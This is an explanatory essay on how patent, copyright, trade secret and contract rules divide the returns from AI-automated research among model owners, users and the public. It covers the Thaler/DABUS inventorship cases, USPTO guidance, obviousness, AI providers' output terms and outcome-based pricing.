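# Intellectual property rules and the concentration of power when AI does the research

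## What intellectual property rules do, and what changes when AI does the research

Intellectual property is the legal right of people and companies to control the use of things with no physical form, such as inventions, texts, program code and confidential know-how. Examples include a drug company's patent and a novelist's copyright. Governments create these rights mainly to encourage people to spend money and effort on new knowledge. The rules were developed when people did all of the inventing.

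AI systems now do a growing part of research. In automated research, AI systems generate, test and develop most of the ideas, while people set goals or approve results. This makes the model owner central, meaning the company that holds an AI model and decides who may use it and on what terms. Intellectual property rules help determine who collects the returns from such research, and may also help determine who is able to do the next round.

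### Why knowledge is hard to sell

The standard account of the problem is Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Knowledge differs from a loaf of bread, which only one person can eat and which the baker can keep until someone pays. A method for hardening steel can serve a thousand factories as well as one, and once a few people know it, the discoverer can do little to keep it from the rest. Economists call such goods public goods.

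If the discoverer sells the method without legal protection, a single buyer can reproduce it at almost no cost and resell it, which ends the discoverer's monopoly. The discoverer could instead keep the method private and use it, but, as Arrow noted, other firms may be better placed to exploit it. Buyers also face a paradox, because they cannot tell what information is worth until they see it, and by then they have it for free.

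A legal right to exclude others eases these difficulties because the inventor can show the invention to a buyer and still charge for its use. Economists say the right raises appropriability, the extent to which whoever pays for an innovation can capture its returns. But one more person can use an existing idea at no cost to society, so any price above the cost of passing the idea on will turn away some people who would have benefited.

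Suppose a firm can spend $30 million to find a coating that makes cutting tools last longer. Forty factories would each gain $1 million from the coating, and another sixty would each gain $300,000, so its total value would be $58 million, well above the cost of finding it.

- If anyone may copy the coating freely, all hundred factories use it and the firm recovers nothing. A firm that foresees this will not do the research.
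- If the firm has an exclusive right and must set one price, it earns $40 million by charging $1 million, against $30 million by charging $300,000. It picks the higher price and makes a profit of $10 million. Sixty factories go without, and $18 million of benefit disappears although supplying them would have cost nothing.

An owner who could charge each factory exactly what the coating was worth to it would avoid that loss, but sellers rarely know enough about every buyer's business to do this. Automated research mainly affects the $30 million. If AI systems sharply cut the cost of the search, society may be giving up the same $18 million for an invention that a much smaller reward would have brought about. However, the cost of validation, the physical testing needed to confirm that a candidate works, may fall far less.

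Knowledge is also an input to further knowledge, and this part of Arrow's argument matters most for control. He gave the example of costly tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Every manufacturer who uses the metal for that reason draws on the discovery, and so does a second inventor who sees the result and tests chemically related metals. A law that made all of them pay in proportion to their use of the discovery would be impossibly intricate, so actual patent laws cover only a narrow part of what inventors learn. Basic research suffers most, because its results serve mainly as a starting point for other people's work. A firm can profit from basic research by withholding the results, but this slows everyone else's research. Arrow concluded that the best allocation of resources to invention would require funding from governments or other bodies that do not have to make a profit.

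Legal rights are only one answer to the problem. WIPO's *Getting the Innovation Ecosystem Ready for AI* (2024), a policy guide from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also lists being first to market, keeping the invention secret, and marketing it well. In some industries, these may matter more to innovators than patents.

### Four kinds of protection

The four legal instruments that matter most in research differ in what they cover, how long they last, whom they bind and how much the owner must reveal.

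| | What it covers | How long it lasts | Whom it binds | What the owner must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | A new, useful and non-obvious product or process | Usually 20 years from filing | Everyone in the country that granted it, including people who later find the same thing independently | How to make and use the invention, in a published document |
| Copyright | The way a text, image, piece of music or program expresses an idea, but not the idea itself | In the United States and the EU, usually the author's life plus 70 years | People who copy the work, but not someone who independently creates a similar one | Nothing, as a condition of protection |
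| Trade secret | Valuable information that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret | As long as the secret holds | People who obtain, use or pass on the information improperly, but not those who find it independently | Nothing; publication ends the protection |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agree on | As long as they agree | The parties to the agreement | Whatever they agree to reveal |

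A patent is a bargain between an inventor and the public. The inventor publishes the details of the invention and in return may exclude others from using it for a limited time. According to WIPO, the public benefits from publication because other inventors can learn from it and avoid paying for the same research twice. Some countries exempt non-commercial research or clinical trials, and competitors can challenge a patent after it is granted. A patent also does not give its owner permission to sell anything. The holder of a drug patent, for example, still needs a drug regulator's approval.

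A patent, unlike a trade secret, protects its owner against rivals who make the same discovery independently. A company that patents a new battery chemistry can stop a rival who discovers it a month later from using it. If the company keeps the chemistry secret instead, it has no claim against that rival, who may even patent it. But a trade secret has no expiry date, and competitors have no published document to learn from.

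Contracts can forbid things that the other three don't. A company that sells access to an AI model may require customers to agree not to use the model's answers to train a competing one, even if copyright doesn't cover those answers. But these terms don't bind a third party who gets the answers from a customer, because that person never agreed to them.

Companies combine these instruments. The owner of an AI model may hold copyright in the program code, keep the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour) as a trade secret, and control by contract how customers use the model.

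### How far AI does the research

At the end of 2026, the best measurements of automated research come from AI companies, which use their own models to develop new ones. Anthropic, which develops Claude, grades tasks by how much of the work the AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any measured category.

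OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in mid-August 2026 its AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human research staff. Pistillo and colleagues note that the figure was 5.7 by November. Hours worked are a limited measure of results on their own. The agents' success rate is a better guide, and it varies by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks concerned with running trained models.

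For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure of two is the middle of a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers.

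*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons for AI research to be automated first: the work is digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have detailed data on their own workflows. As a result, automation has gone far in the field that produces the tools for automating other fields.

People still make the high-level decisions. At OpenAI they set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, adds that human scientists remain better at the practical understanding of experiments and at telling which questions are important rather than just tractable.

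Outside computing, the larger obstacle is physical. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of producing one more hypothesis to approach zero while laboratories, materials and trial volunteers stay scarce. Software can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone has to try to make a crystal in a laboratory to learn whether it can exist and what it does. Trials of a proposed drug molecule can take a decade. Robotic laboratories can take over some of this work, and King describes systems that choose, run and interpret their own experiments within a defined field, but they still need equipment that somebody owns.

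### Who can claim the returns

At least five parties could therefore claim returns from automated research. The model owner may sell access to the model or use it for its own research. The user is a person or firm that uses someone else's model to work on a research problem, often with data and expertise that the model owner lacks. The compute owner supplies the chips and data centres that models run on, and the laboratory owner supplies the means to validate results. The public gains when discoveries make products cheaper or better, and gains more directly when knowledge enters the public domain, where anyone may use it without permission or payment.

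One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for instance, trains its own models on chips it designs, in its own data centres. A university may be both a user and a laboratory owner. How much a claimant receives depends partly on its legal rights and partly on how easily the other parties could replace it.

Discussions of who "owns" AI inventions often confuse legal title to an invention, a share of the income from it, and control over future research. These can belong to different parties. Suppose a small biotechnology company rents access to a model and asks it for molecules that might block a certain protein. The company's chemists choose one, alter it and obtain a patent. The company cannot afford clinical trials, so it licenses the patent to a large drug maker for 5% of sales. If the drug eventually sells $1 billion a year, the biotechnology company holds the title and receives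 $50 million a year. The drug maker receives the other $950 million, from which it has to pay for its trials and factories.

The model owner, meanwhile, has earned a few thousand dollars in usage fees. The following year, it finishes a much stronger model. It decides whether the biotechnology company, the drug maker or anyone else may use the new model, and it may prefer to keep it for its own drug programme. If no other model is nearly as capable, the model owner controls future research, even though it has no claim on the patent and almost no share in the sales.

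Changing one of the three may leave the others unchanged. If the patent office had refused the patent because the chemists contributed too little, rival manufacturers could have copied the molecule, and both the biotechnology company and the drug maker would probably have earned less. But the model owner would have been just as free to withhold its next model. Title can still sometimes turn into control. A patent on a drug blocks copies of one product, whereas a patent on a research method that every later project needs would give its owner a say over all those projects. Arrow's point about knowledge as an input applies here to the tools of research.

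### What counts as a concentration of power

Power is concentrated when one party or a few can act on matters of wide importance and others cannot check them. King warns that AI systems able to do science on their own could concentrate scientific power.

A company can have high profits or a large market share without having concentrated power. The owner of the only effective drug for a disease may earn billions a year, but regulators decide what it may claim about the drug, courts hear challenges to its patent, and its exclusive right expires on a known date. A firm might sell 90% of a country's accounting software and still have to please customers who could switch within a month. Conversely, a company that keeps its strongest model for internal research has no share of any market for that model. It could lose money for years and still reach a position where no one else could match its work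 or test its claims. Whether returns from research lead to such a position depends on how long a lead lasts and who can catch up.

Intellectual property rules affect outside checks on AI companies as well as financial rewards. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its assessment but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But readers outside the company cannot examine much of the evidence behind those conclusions, because the confidentiality that protects Anthropic's research from its rivals also keeps it from them.

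## Who can legally own an invention made by AI

The biotechnology company with the protein-blocking molecule held its patent because its chemists had altered what the model produced. Patent law in most countries gives the first right in an invention to the person who made it. Companies get that right from the inventor, usually through an employment contract that requires staff to hand over what they invent. The US Supreme Court held in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011) that a university did not automatically own an invention its researcher had made with federal money. If no person made the invention, neither the model's owner nor the user who typed the request has anyone to get the right from.

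### The Thaler cases

Stephen Thaler, a US technologist, has asked courts around the world what happens when an invention has no human inventor. He says that DABUS, an AI system he built, produced two inventions unaided. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) describes them as a beacon that flashes in an unusual pattern to attract attention and a drinks container with a fractal shape. In 2019 Thaler applied for US patents on both and named DABUS as the sole inventor. He stated that he had not contributed to the conception of either and attached a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself.

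In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, rejected the applications almost entirely because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in American statutes ordinarily means a human being. Thaler argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, but the judges called this speculative and said it could not override the law's clear text. They did not examine whether DABUS, Thaler's AI system, had invented anything, because the patent office had not disputed his account. They also left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

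The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023 and addressed ownership in more detail. Thaler argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The court replied that this principle applies to physical things, and that owning a machine does not give someone the right to patent what it devises. It added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

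Other countries mostly require a human inventor too. A board of appeal at the European Patent Office refused to accept DABUS as an inventor in 2021. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court did the same in January 2025, and China's patent office accepts only natural persons as inventors. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, by Singh, Sareen and Joshi, describes the same rule in India. South Africa did grant Thaler a patent with DABUS as inventor, but its office does not examine the merits of applications. Such a filing cannot secure an earlier date in the United States, because the patent office there rejects priority claims based on a foreign application whose only named inventor is an AI.

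In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor but let Thaler name himself, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. Countries also differ in how strictly they enforce the rule. *Patentability of Synthetic Creativity* (Wang, 2025) observes that European and German patent law call for a true inventor but lack the means to enforce this. In Germany, for instance, only the person whose invention someone else took can challenge a patent on that ground, and no such person exists when a machine made the invention. An AI-made molecule might therefore remain patented in Germany but lose its patent in an American court.

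### Testing conception on three cases

Under US law, an inventor is a person who conceived the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete invention in their mind. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) applies this test to work done with AI. The person must have had "a particular solution to the problem at hand", not just a goal, and the idea must have been clear enough that carrying it out took only ordinary skill. AI systems count as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and may supply ideas without becoming co-inventors.

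The document replaced guidance from February 2024, which had examiners use the Pannu factors, a test for joint inventors, to decide whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention. The USPTO now uses that test only for disputes between people. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions. The administration changed, and the new one wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents. Sterne Kessler, a US patent law firm, objects that the new version merges the question of who conceived the invention with the question of whom an applicant may name as the inventor. The guidance does not bind courts, so the harder cases remain open.

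A chemist who types "find a cure for pancreatic cancer" and gets back a molecule that works had conceived nothing before the model answered, because she had a goal but no solution. She could argue that she conceived the molecule when she read the answer, since she then had a complete idea of it in her mind. The guidance gives her some support, because its test concerns what a person knew and it quotes old case law allowing inventors to draw on books and conversation. But US courts do not treat someone who learns a whole invention from another person as its inventor, and it would be odd if learning it from a machine counted for more. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) takes the strict view that such a prompt records only a research goal, however carefully the company dates and stores it.

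A more precise request strengthens her claim to be the inventor, but how much depends on what she leaves to the model. Suppose she specifies the protein, the pocket on its surface and the core of the molecule, and asks which of forty side groups fits best. Any competent colleague could work through them by routine methods, so she has a reasonable case. If her request leaves ten million possible structures, it defines what would count as the answer without containing it. She may recognise the right structure when she sees it and still not have conceived it. US courts have required the inventor of a chemical compound to know its structure and a way to make it.

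The law firm Nixon Peabody is more generous. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the firm's advice, gives an example of a prompt specific enough to show that the AI merely followed instructions. The user supplies genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and asks for genes that meet set conditions. Relying on such a prompt seems safer for a patent on the search method, which the user devised, than for one on the genes the search finds.

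In the third case, the model proposes a molecule that damages the liver. The chemist works out which part causes the damage, replaces that part, and shows that the new version is safe and still effective. Her claim to the altered molecule is much stronger than in the other two cases because she had its specific structure in mind and can explain why it is better.

Running the tests would probably not have been enough to make someone an inventor. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the source of the USPTO's definition of conception, company scientists had the idea of using the drug AZT against HIV, and government scientists ran tests that showed it worked on the virus in human cells. The Federal Circuit held that the government scientists were not co-inventors on five of the six patents, because the company's idea was already complete.

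Choosing among a model's suggestions falls somewhere in between. According to IPWatchdog, it depends on whether the engineer understands the choice. An engineer who can explain why the chosen candidate succeeds where the rest fail has in effect described the invention, while one who can't has done much less. Companies tend to keep the chosen design and discard the rejected ones, which removes the best evidence that anyone understood the difference.

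### Whether one bad claim can sink a whole patent

A patent ends with numbered claims, each of which defines something the owner may stop others from making or using. The chemist's patent might cover the model's original molecule in claim 1, her altered version in claim 2, and a dose she worked out in claim 3. Claim 1 is vulnerable because, according to Sterne Kessler's *When AI Is the Inventor the Patent Problem Starts Before Filing*, an invention that no human conceived has no lawful inventor and cannot be validly patented. Courts usually judge each claim separately, so claims 2 and 3 might still be valid. An argument based on *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, which the Federal Circuit decided in April 2026, would, if accepted, invalidate all three.

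The case did not involve AI. Fortress, which sells railings, designed a cable-railing panel with help from two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm but named neither in its two patents. During a lawsuit, Fortress conceded that both men were co-inventors. It added one but could not find the other, Hua-Ping Huang. A court may correct the list of inventors only after notifying everyone concerned, so the court could not add Huang. The Federal Circuit held that a patent is invalid if its list of inventors is wrong and cannot be corrected. Fortress lost both patents entirely, although nobody doubted that its own people had done part of the inventing.

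VK Law's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* applies this reasoning to AI. If an AI system were a true co-inventor, a patent that left it out would list its inventors incorrectly. The owner could never correct the list, because *Thaler v. Vidal* forbids naming an AI. The whole patent would then fail, including the claims that people did conceive. 商傳媒 reports that Nixon Peabody compares a single claim without a human inventor to a poison pill.

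One step in the argument is weak, because if an AI cannot legally be an inventor, a list of inventors without it arguably leaves nobody out. VK Law itself concludes that courts should treat AI as a tool, which avoids the problem. Fortress had also conceded a fact that a challenger would normally have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. IPWatchdog notes that a record too thin to show who conceived an invention also cannot prove that the named inventor did not. A complete log of prompts and answers may be more dangerous, because it could show a court that claim 1 came straight from the model. Until a court rules on the point, the cautious course is to put AI-made and human-made material in separate patents.

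Fortress challenged the *Fortress Iron* ruling in its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the decision gives every contributor a "kill switch" over a patent, even contributors who have signed away all rights in it. When Fortress filed the petition in May, it had found Huang and asked the USPTO to add him, but the office had not yet done so.

### An unowned invention or a false inventor

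When an AI did the inventing, a patent applicant cannot truthfully name a human inventor. Without a patent, rivals who learn of the invention may use it freely, and publishing it puts it in the public domain. Whoever holds the invention may therefore prefer to keep it secret.

A person could instead sign as the inventor of something an AI invented. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and an examiner does not normally see the laboratory's chat logs. The office refused Thaler's application because he told it that he had not invented anything. An applicant who claimed to have invented the same beacon might well have got a patent, if the beacon met the other requirements.

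Falsely naming someone as the inventor causes problems later, when the patent is valuable enough for a rival to challenge. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should treat doubt about who invented something as a separate risk and lower the price accordingly. For example, if a patent would be worth $200 million with certain validity, a 20% chance that a court will find no human inventor reduces its value by $40 million, before legal costs.

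Better records reduce the discount. IPWatchdog recommends that the inventor write a dated statement at the time, describing the solution and saying plainly what the AI contributed. A large drug company can make this routine in every project. A small firm or a university laboratory may not learn that it needed such a statement until a buyer's lawyers ask for one. The present rule therefore favours users over model owners, especially users with skilled staff and good lawyers.

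### Proposals for who should own AI inventions

Ryan Abbott, the law professor who argued Thaler's case before the Federal Circuit, proposed in *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016) that the law recognise AI systems as inventors and give their patents to the systems' owners. He argues that this rule would fit ordinary ideas of property, reward people for building inventive machines and remove the reason to name a false inventor. The parties could still assign ownership to someone else by contract.

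Abbott's rule does more than any of the other proposals to turn control of models into ownership of inventions. A biotechnology company that rents a model would start with no title to the molecule and have to bargain for it. A company that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines might count as the owner of its copy, which would make such models more attractive. But if the strongest models are available only by subscription, the rule would give their owners a first claim on inventions in every field where customers use the models.

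Sterne Kessler proposed a different change to the law in August 2026, mainly with drug research in mind. Congress would let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without identifying any inventor, replace the word "individual" in the Patent Act with "inventive entity", and drop the inventor's oath. The firm warns that the present approach will lead to invalid patents, more secrecy and less investment in new drugs. Under its plan, applicants would no longer have to look for a human conception that may never have happened. However, somebody would still have to own the invention before they could file. Without an inventor as the first owner, ownership would depend largely on the contract between the model's owner and its user, and so on which of them had more bargaining power.

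The third possibility needs no new law. IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* argues that people who train a model to solve one particular problem, such as blocking a certain enzyme, may have contributed to the conception of what it finds. The makers of a general chatbot would have no such claim. The USPTO's 2024 guidance said that designing or training an AI to elicit a particular solution could make someone an inventor. The office has withdrawn that guidance, but the ordinary test for joint inventors still applies between developers and users because both are people.

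Success would give a developer's employer a lot of leverage, because each co-owner of a US patent may use the whole invention without paying the others. The biotechnology company expected $50 million a year from a drug maker that wanted to be the only seller. If the model's developer could license the same molecule to a second drug maker, the first would have little reason to pay so much.

| Rule | First owner of the molecule | Who gains most |
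|---|---|---|
| Present US law, if a chemist conceived it | The chemist, then her employer | Users with skilled staff and good records |
| Present US law, if nobody conceived it | Nobody | Rival manufacturers and the public, once the molecule is known |
| Abbott's rule | The model owner | Owners of the strongest models |
| Filing without a named inventor | Probably whoever the contract names | The side with more bargaining power |
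| Developers as co-inventors | The chemist and the developers, then their employers jointly | Makers of specialised research models |

### Obviousness when everyone has an AI

An invention with an undisputed human inventor is still unpatentable if it was obvious. Courts and examiners ask whether it would have been obvious to a hypothetical person with ordinary skill in the field who knows everything published before the filing date. How the real inventor got there does not matter, so using a quick AI search does not disqualify an invention. In *Thaler v. Vidal* the Federal Circuit noted that an invention may be non-obvious even if it resulted from routine testing, and that patent law requires no flash of genius.

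Abbott's *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) argues that the imaginary person should have the tools that real researchers have. Once chemists ordinarily work with AI, courts should picture a chemist equipped with AI. When machines do most of the inventing in a field, courts should ask what would be obvious to the machine. Abbott suggests they could test this by checking whether a standard machine can reproduce the invention. As the machines improved, fewer inventions would qualify for patents, until almost everything was obvious.

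Suppose a court tests whether a new tool coating is obvious by running a standard model 100 times on the problem the coating solves. The coating looks obvious if 70 runs produce it, but the answer is much less clear if only two do. The result depends on the wording of the problem and how much compute the model may use. A model trained after the filing date may have learned about the coating from the patent, so the court would need one trained before that date.

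Under US law, obviousness also depends on whether a skilled person would have had a reasonable expectation of success. A model that lists the right molecule among 10,000 untested candidates gives little reason to expect that molecule to work. Where validation is slow and expensive, some inventions could therefore remain non-obvious even to a chemist with an excellent model.

Abbott's standard would remove many patents on things that anyone with a common model could find. However, a company with a much stronger, unreleased model could still patent inventions that the tools in ordinary use could not find, so the remaining patents would go disproportionately to the owners of the best private models. A court could instead set the bar at the level of the best private model, but it would then need access to that model, and users of weaker models would find it even harder to get a patent.

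In April 2024, the USPTO asked for public comments on how AI should affect the skilled person's abilities. Its November 2025 guidance deals only with inventorship.

### Machine-written prior art

Anything public before the filing date counts as prior art, the existing knowledge against which examiners judge whether an invention is new and non-obvious. The US statute does not require prior art to have a human author. In 2016 the artist and engineer Alexander Reben launched All Prior Art, a project that recombined text from existing patents and published the results so that nobody could patent them. Much of its output made little sense, but current models can produce candidates that a chemist would take seriously.

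A publication defeats a later patent claim for lack of novelty only if the public can access it and it enables a skilled person to make the thing described. For example, a searchable website might list a million machine-designed molecules, each with a workable recipe. If a company discovers years later that one of them relieves arthritis, it can no longer patent the molecule itself, but it may be able to patent the use against arthritis, which was not described on the website. A patent on the use is usually weaker because rivals can sell the same molecule for other purposes.

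A publication with poor instructions can still obstruct a patent application. When judging obviousness, examiners may rely on anything a document teaches, even if the document would not enable anyone to make the whole invention. US examiners may also presume that a publication does enable it, so the applicant has to show that it doesn't. A publisher may be able to produce a million entries for very little money, while each applicant has to pay an expert to explain why one of them would not have worked.

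A university group could use this method to keep a field open to everyone, but a model owner could also use it to weaken the patents that drug companies depend on to recover the cost of trials. The publisher would usually give up the chance to patent the molecules itself, which matters less to a company that earns its money by selling access to the model.

### Copyright in AI output

US copyright also requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Thaler could not register a picture that he said another of his AI systems had made by itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The US Copyright Office says that a prompt alone does not make the user an author, although people can hold copyright in what they add, select or arrange. In research, this affects reports, diagrams and code but not discoveries, because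 copyright never covers ideas. If an AI wrote a laboratory's analysis software with no creative human contribution, a rival who lawfully obtained a copy could reuse it without infringing copyright. The laboratory would have to protect the code through secrecy or a contract with whoever received it.

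## How contracts divide the gains between model owners and users

When the biotechnology company rented its model, it accepted the provider's standard terms. These cover what rights the provider may claim in the molecule and how it may use the data the chemists typed in. They also leave the provider free to set its prices and choose its customers, which can affect how the gains are divided more than any ownership clause does.

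### Who owns the output

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer "owns its Outputs", meaning the model's responses, and Anthropic assigns to the customer its "right, title and interest (if any)" in them. OpenAI makes the same assignment in nearly the same words, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, found that it was still in OpenAI's terms in August 2026. Google promises slightly less in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), saying only that it "won't claim ownership" of generated content, and it kept that phrase in a later version.

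| | Title to outputs | Same output for other customers | Use of business customers' data to improve models | Use of data from personal or free accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customer owns them; Anthropic assigns any rights it has | The terms do not prevent it | Only if the customer opts in | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| OpenAI | Customer owns them; OpenAI assigns any rights it has | The terms warn that this may happen | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Yes, unless the user opts out |
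| Google | Google does not claim them | Google reserves the right to do this | No, for paid services | Yes, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |

The words "if any" mean that the provider hands over whatever rights it has without promising that it has any, as someone signing a quitclaim deed does with land. If no human conceived the molecule, US law recognises no patent right in it, so Anthropic has none to assign. The customer still gets Anthropic's agreement not to claim the molecule, but that agreement binds nobody else.

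Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?* (2024), a lawyer's guide, warns that other people could generate identical output and that a customer without copyright cannot stop them. Suppose a second biotechnology company asks the same model about the same protein and gets the same molecule. Each company owns the response it received. Only a patent would let one company stop the other from selling the drug, and a contract with the provider cannot create one.

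The assignment matters more when the provider does have a right. If the developers of a specialised model counted as co-inventors, the phrase "hereby assigns" would probably pass their employer's share of the patent to the customer automatically. In Stanford v. Roche, a researcher had agreed to assign his future inventions to Stanford, and later signed a form saying he did "hereby assign" them to another company. The Federal Circuit held that the other company's form took effect first. A customer still has reasons to be careful. Anthropic's terms define outputs as responses, without mentioning inventions described in them, and the assignment depends on the customer having complied with the terms.

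A customer who owns a model's output can still infringe someone else's patent by using it. Anthropic promises to defend customers against many intellectual property claims, but excludes claims that arise from using a patented invention contained in an output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover claims that an output infringes someone's rights, but not if the customer has modified the output. A chemist who alters a molecule suggested by a model strengthens her claim to be its inventor, but she loses OpenAI's protection if the altered molecule infringes an existing patent.

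### Asking for a share of the discovery

In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company might want more than usage fees. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar 2026), she predicted new business models as AI moves into fields such as scientific research and drug discovery: "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." The Information reported that, at a panel in Davos, she gave the example of OpenAI taking a "license to the drug that is discovered".

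Some people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of its users' discoveries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, OpenAI's Kevin Weil replied that Friar was talking about partnerships that large organisations had shown interest in. He said that OpenAI had no such deals at the time, and that any future one would be a bespoke agreement with a company and would not affect individual users.

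Such a deal would be compatible with the ownership clause, because OpenAI could collect a royalty under a separate contract without owning anything. It might not even need a patent. In *Aronson v. Quick Point Pencil* (1979), a manufacturer had agreed to pay 5% of sales for a new keyholder design, or 2.5% if the inventor failed to get a patent. The patent office refused the patent and rivals copied the keyholder, but the US Supreme Court held that the manufacturer still had to pay the 2.5%. A model owner could likewise collect royalties on a molecule with no legal inventor. But rivals who copied the molecule would owe nothing, which limits how much a customer could afford to pay.

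Owners of laboratory tools have made similar demands before. In the 1990s, DuPont's licence for its patented cancer-prone mouse gave the company a say in commercial products that researchers developed with the animal.

Providers have begun to use outcome-based pricing in simpler settings. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* relays a report from 30 August 2026 that some of OpenAI's major customers pay only when the AI does its job. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, negotiates some contracts that base the charge on how much its AI raises revenue or cuts costs. The payments company Stripe has warned that the parties could argue over what caused an outcome, since a rise in sales may come from a marketing campaign or the time of year.

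Arguments over how much a model contributed would be worse in drug research, because several teams work for years between the model's suggestion and the first sale. A royalty on a named molecule avoids having to measure that contribution. But the parties would have to agree in advance which molecules count, and the provider would need enough access to the customer's records to check.

A royalty can be a good bargain for the user. Suppose a project needs $2 million of model use and has a 5% chance of producing a drug. A provider that waives the fee in return for a royalty needs $40 million from each success to break even. If a successful drug sells $1 billion a year for ten years, a royalty of 0.4% of sales would cover that, ignoring the cost of waiting. A small company that could not raise $2 million in advance might accept those terms. But a provider strong enough to demand 5% would collect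 $500 million from each success, mostly because of its bargaining position rather than the risk it took.

### Charging by what the customer gains

A provider can also take a large share of the gains through its ordinary price if customers have no good alternative. Suppose a research project is worth $50 million to a drug company if it uses the best model, $40 million if it uses the second-best and $10 million if it uses neither. Running either model costs $1 million, and any rival provider charges only that.

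| Competition | The most that the owner of the best model can charge |
|---|---|
| No rival | $40 million |
| A rival with the second-best model | $11 million |
| A rival with an equally good model | $1 million |

If the provider of the best model has no rival, the drug company will pay any price that leaves it at least the $10 million it could have made without a model. If the company can rent the second-best model for $1 million and keep $39 million, the leading provider has to leave it at least that much. If it can rent an equally good model at cost, the leading provider has to match that price. The drug company owns the patent in every case, but its share of the gain depends on how far ahead the best model is for this project. Two providers may therefore be enough to keep prices low in one field but have little effect on them in another.

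A provider can charge the full amount only if it knows what the project is worth. A published price per word of output is the same whether the model is describing a promising molecule or writing a poem, and customers have an incentive to understate their gains. Outcome-based contracts partly solve this problem because the payment rises once the gain is visible. Selling separate versions of a model to particular industries could also help, since a drug company can usually pay more than a school.

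A customer that has built its laboratory's software around one model is in a weak position when the price rises. Anthropic can raise its published rates on 30 days' notice, and OpenAI on 14. A drug programme takes years, so a company that expects to depend on a model might want to negotiate a longer price guarantee before it starts.

### Restricting access to the best model

A model owner may refuse to sell its best model to some customers at any price. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to limit certain models to customers it admits to special programmes, and to suspend or end their access. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit preview models to evaluation and testing and forbid customers to disclose the outputs to third parties, unless Google permits it in writing. In a 2023 version, Google Cloud also stated that it did not assert ownership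 of the outputs. A customer could therefore own a molecule generated by a preview model and still need Google's permission to send it to an outside laboratory.

Providers can have good reasons for such limits. A preview model may be unreliable, and a provider needs to know something about who is using a model that is useful for cyberattacks. But the same limits could give favoured customers a commercial advantage.

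Early access is especially valuable when companies are racing to file patents. If a new model finds in a week what the old one finds in six months, a drug company with three months' early access could file patents on most of the promising molecules for a protein before its rivals have any. The model owner could sell that head start to the highest bidder or use it for its own drug programme.

If another provider has a model nearly as good, it can serve the companies that the first provider turned away, so withholding access mostly costs the first provider money. Competition helps less if every leading provider keeps its best model for internal use, because customers can then choose only among models weaker than the ones the providers use themselves.

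### Model owners as inventors

Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI. Isomorphic and Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together. When they published it in May 2024, outside scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit, while Isomorphic was already using it on its own drug projects. Academics gained access to the code that November, but companies still could not use it commercially.

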